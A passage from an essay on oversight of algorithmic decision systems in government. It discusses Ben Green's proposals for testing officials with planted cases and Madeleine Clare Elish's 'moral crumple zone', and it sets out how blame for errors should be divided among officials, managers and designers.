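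Laboratory results may also not predict how officials behave in the office, where errors are rarer and mistakes have consequences. Green therefore wants monitoring to continue after launch. A small pilot with planted cases would be a stronger test than a laboratory experiment, because it would measure real officials under their normal workload. The agency could expand the system only if the pilot met a standard set in advance.

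Democratic approval is the weakest part of the proposal. Australia's home care algorithm had a legal mandate, but that did not guarantee a safe design. Green's procedure would at least have required the government to publish evidence first. Yet a council that approves a technical report it cannot evaluate may legitimise a flawed system as much as an official who signs the system's decisions.

An agency can also have good reason to include a discretion point where officials correct few errors. A claimant may want someone to hear why she cannot pay the rent, and deciding what to do about it requires judgement that a fixed rule cannot supply. In that case, the agency should describe the official's task as considering hardship, not as checking the software's arithmetic.

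### When blame should rest elsewhere

In 2019 the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish described how the person nearest to an automated system can become a "moral crumple zone". That person takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the system and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

Green, who draws on Elish's work, gives the example of a Black man in Detroit whom police arrested because of a false facial recognition match. The companies behind the software blamed the officers who used it. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the department disciplined the detective and his commanding officer. Yet the chief himself had said the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detective should have investigated further, but the chief and the companies had given him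 an unreliable tool.

Green would reduce officials' share of the blame, without making them immune, according to whether the agency should have used the algorithm at all and whether anyone could reasonably expect people to oversee it. Planted cases can help answer the second question. If nine in ten officials with the same time and documents notice a particular kind of error, it is fair to ask an official who missed it why. If only two in ten notice it, the agency knew, or could have known, that its safeguard would usually fail.

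By this standard, Keller bears little blame for missing a complicated error in 135 seconds, but more if he ignores a claimant's letter explaining it. The managers who set his workload are responsible for the errors that more time would have prevented. If an official repeatedly reports that the program misreads early wage payments and nobody fixes it, responsibility for later mistakes of that kind shifts to whoever received the reports.

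The designers are responsible for errors that the program repeats in every similar case, such as counting an early wage payment in the wrong month. An agency that ordered the program without testing it on early paydays shares that responsibility, and cannot shift it to the official by adding an "approve" button. The specification should therefore name both the person responsible for the program's rules and the official who decides each case.
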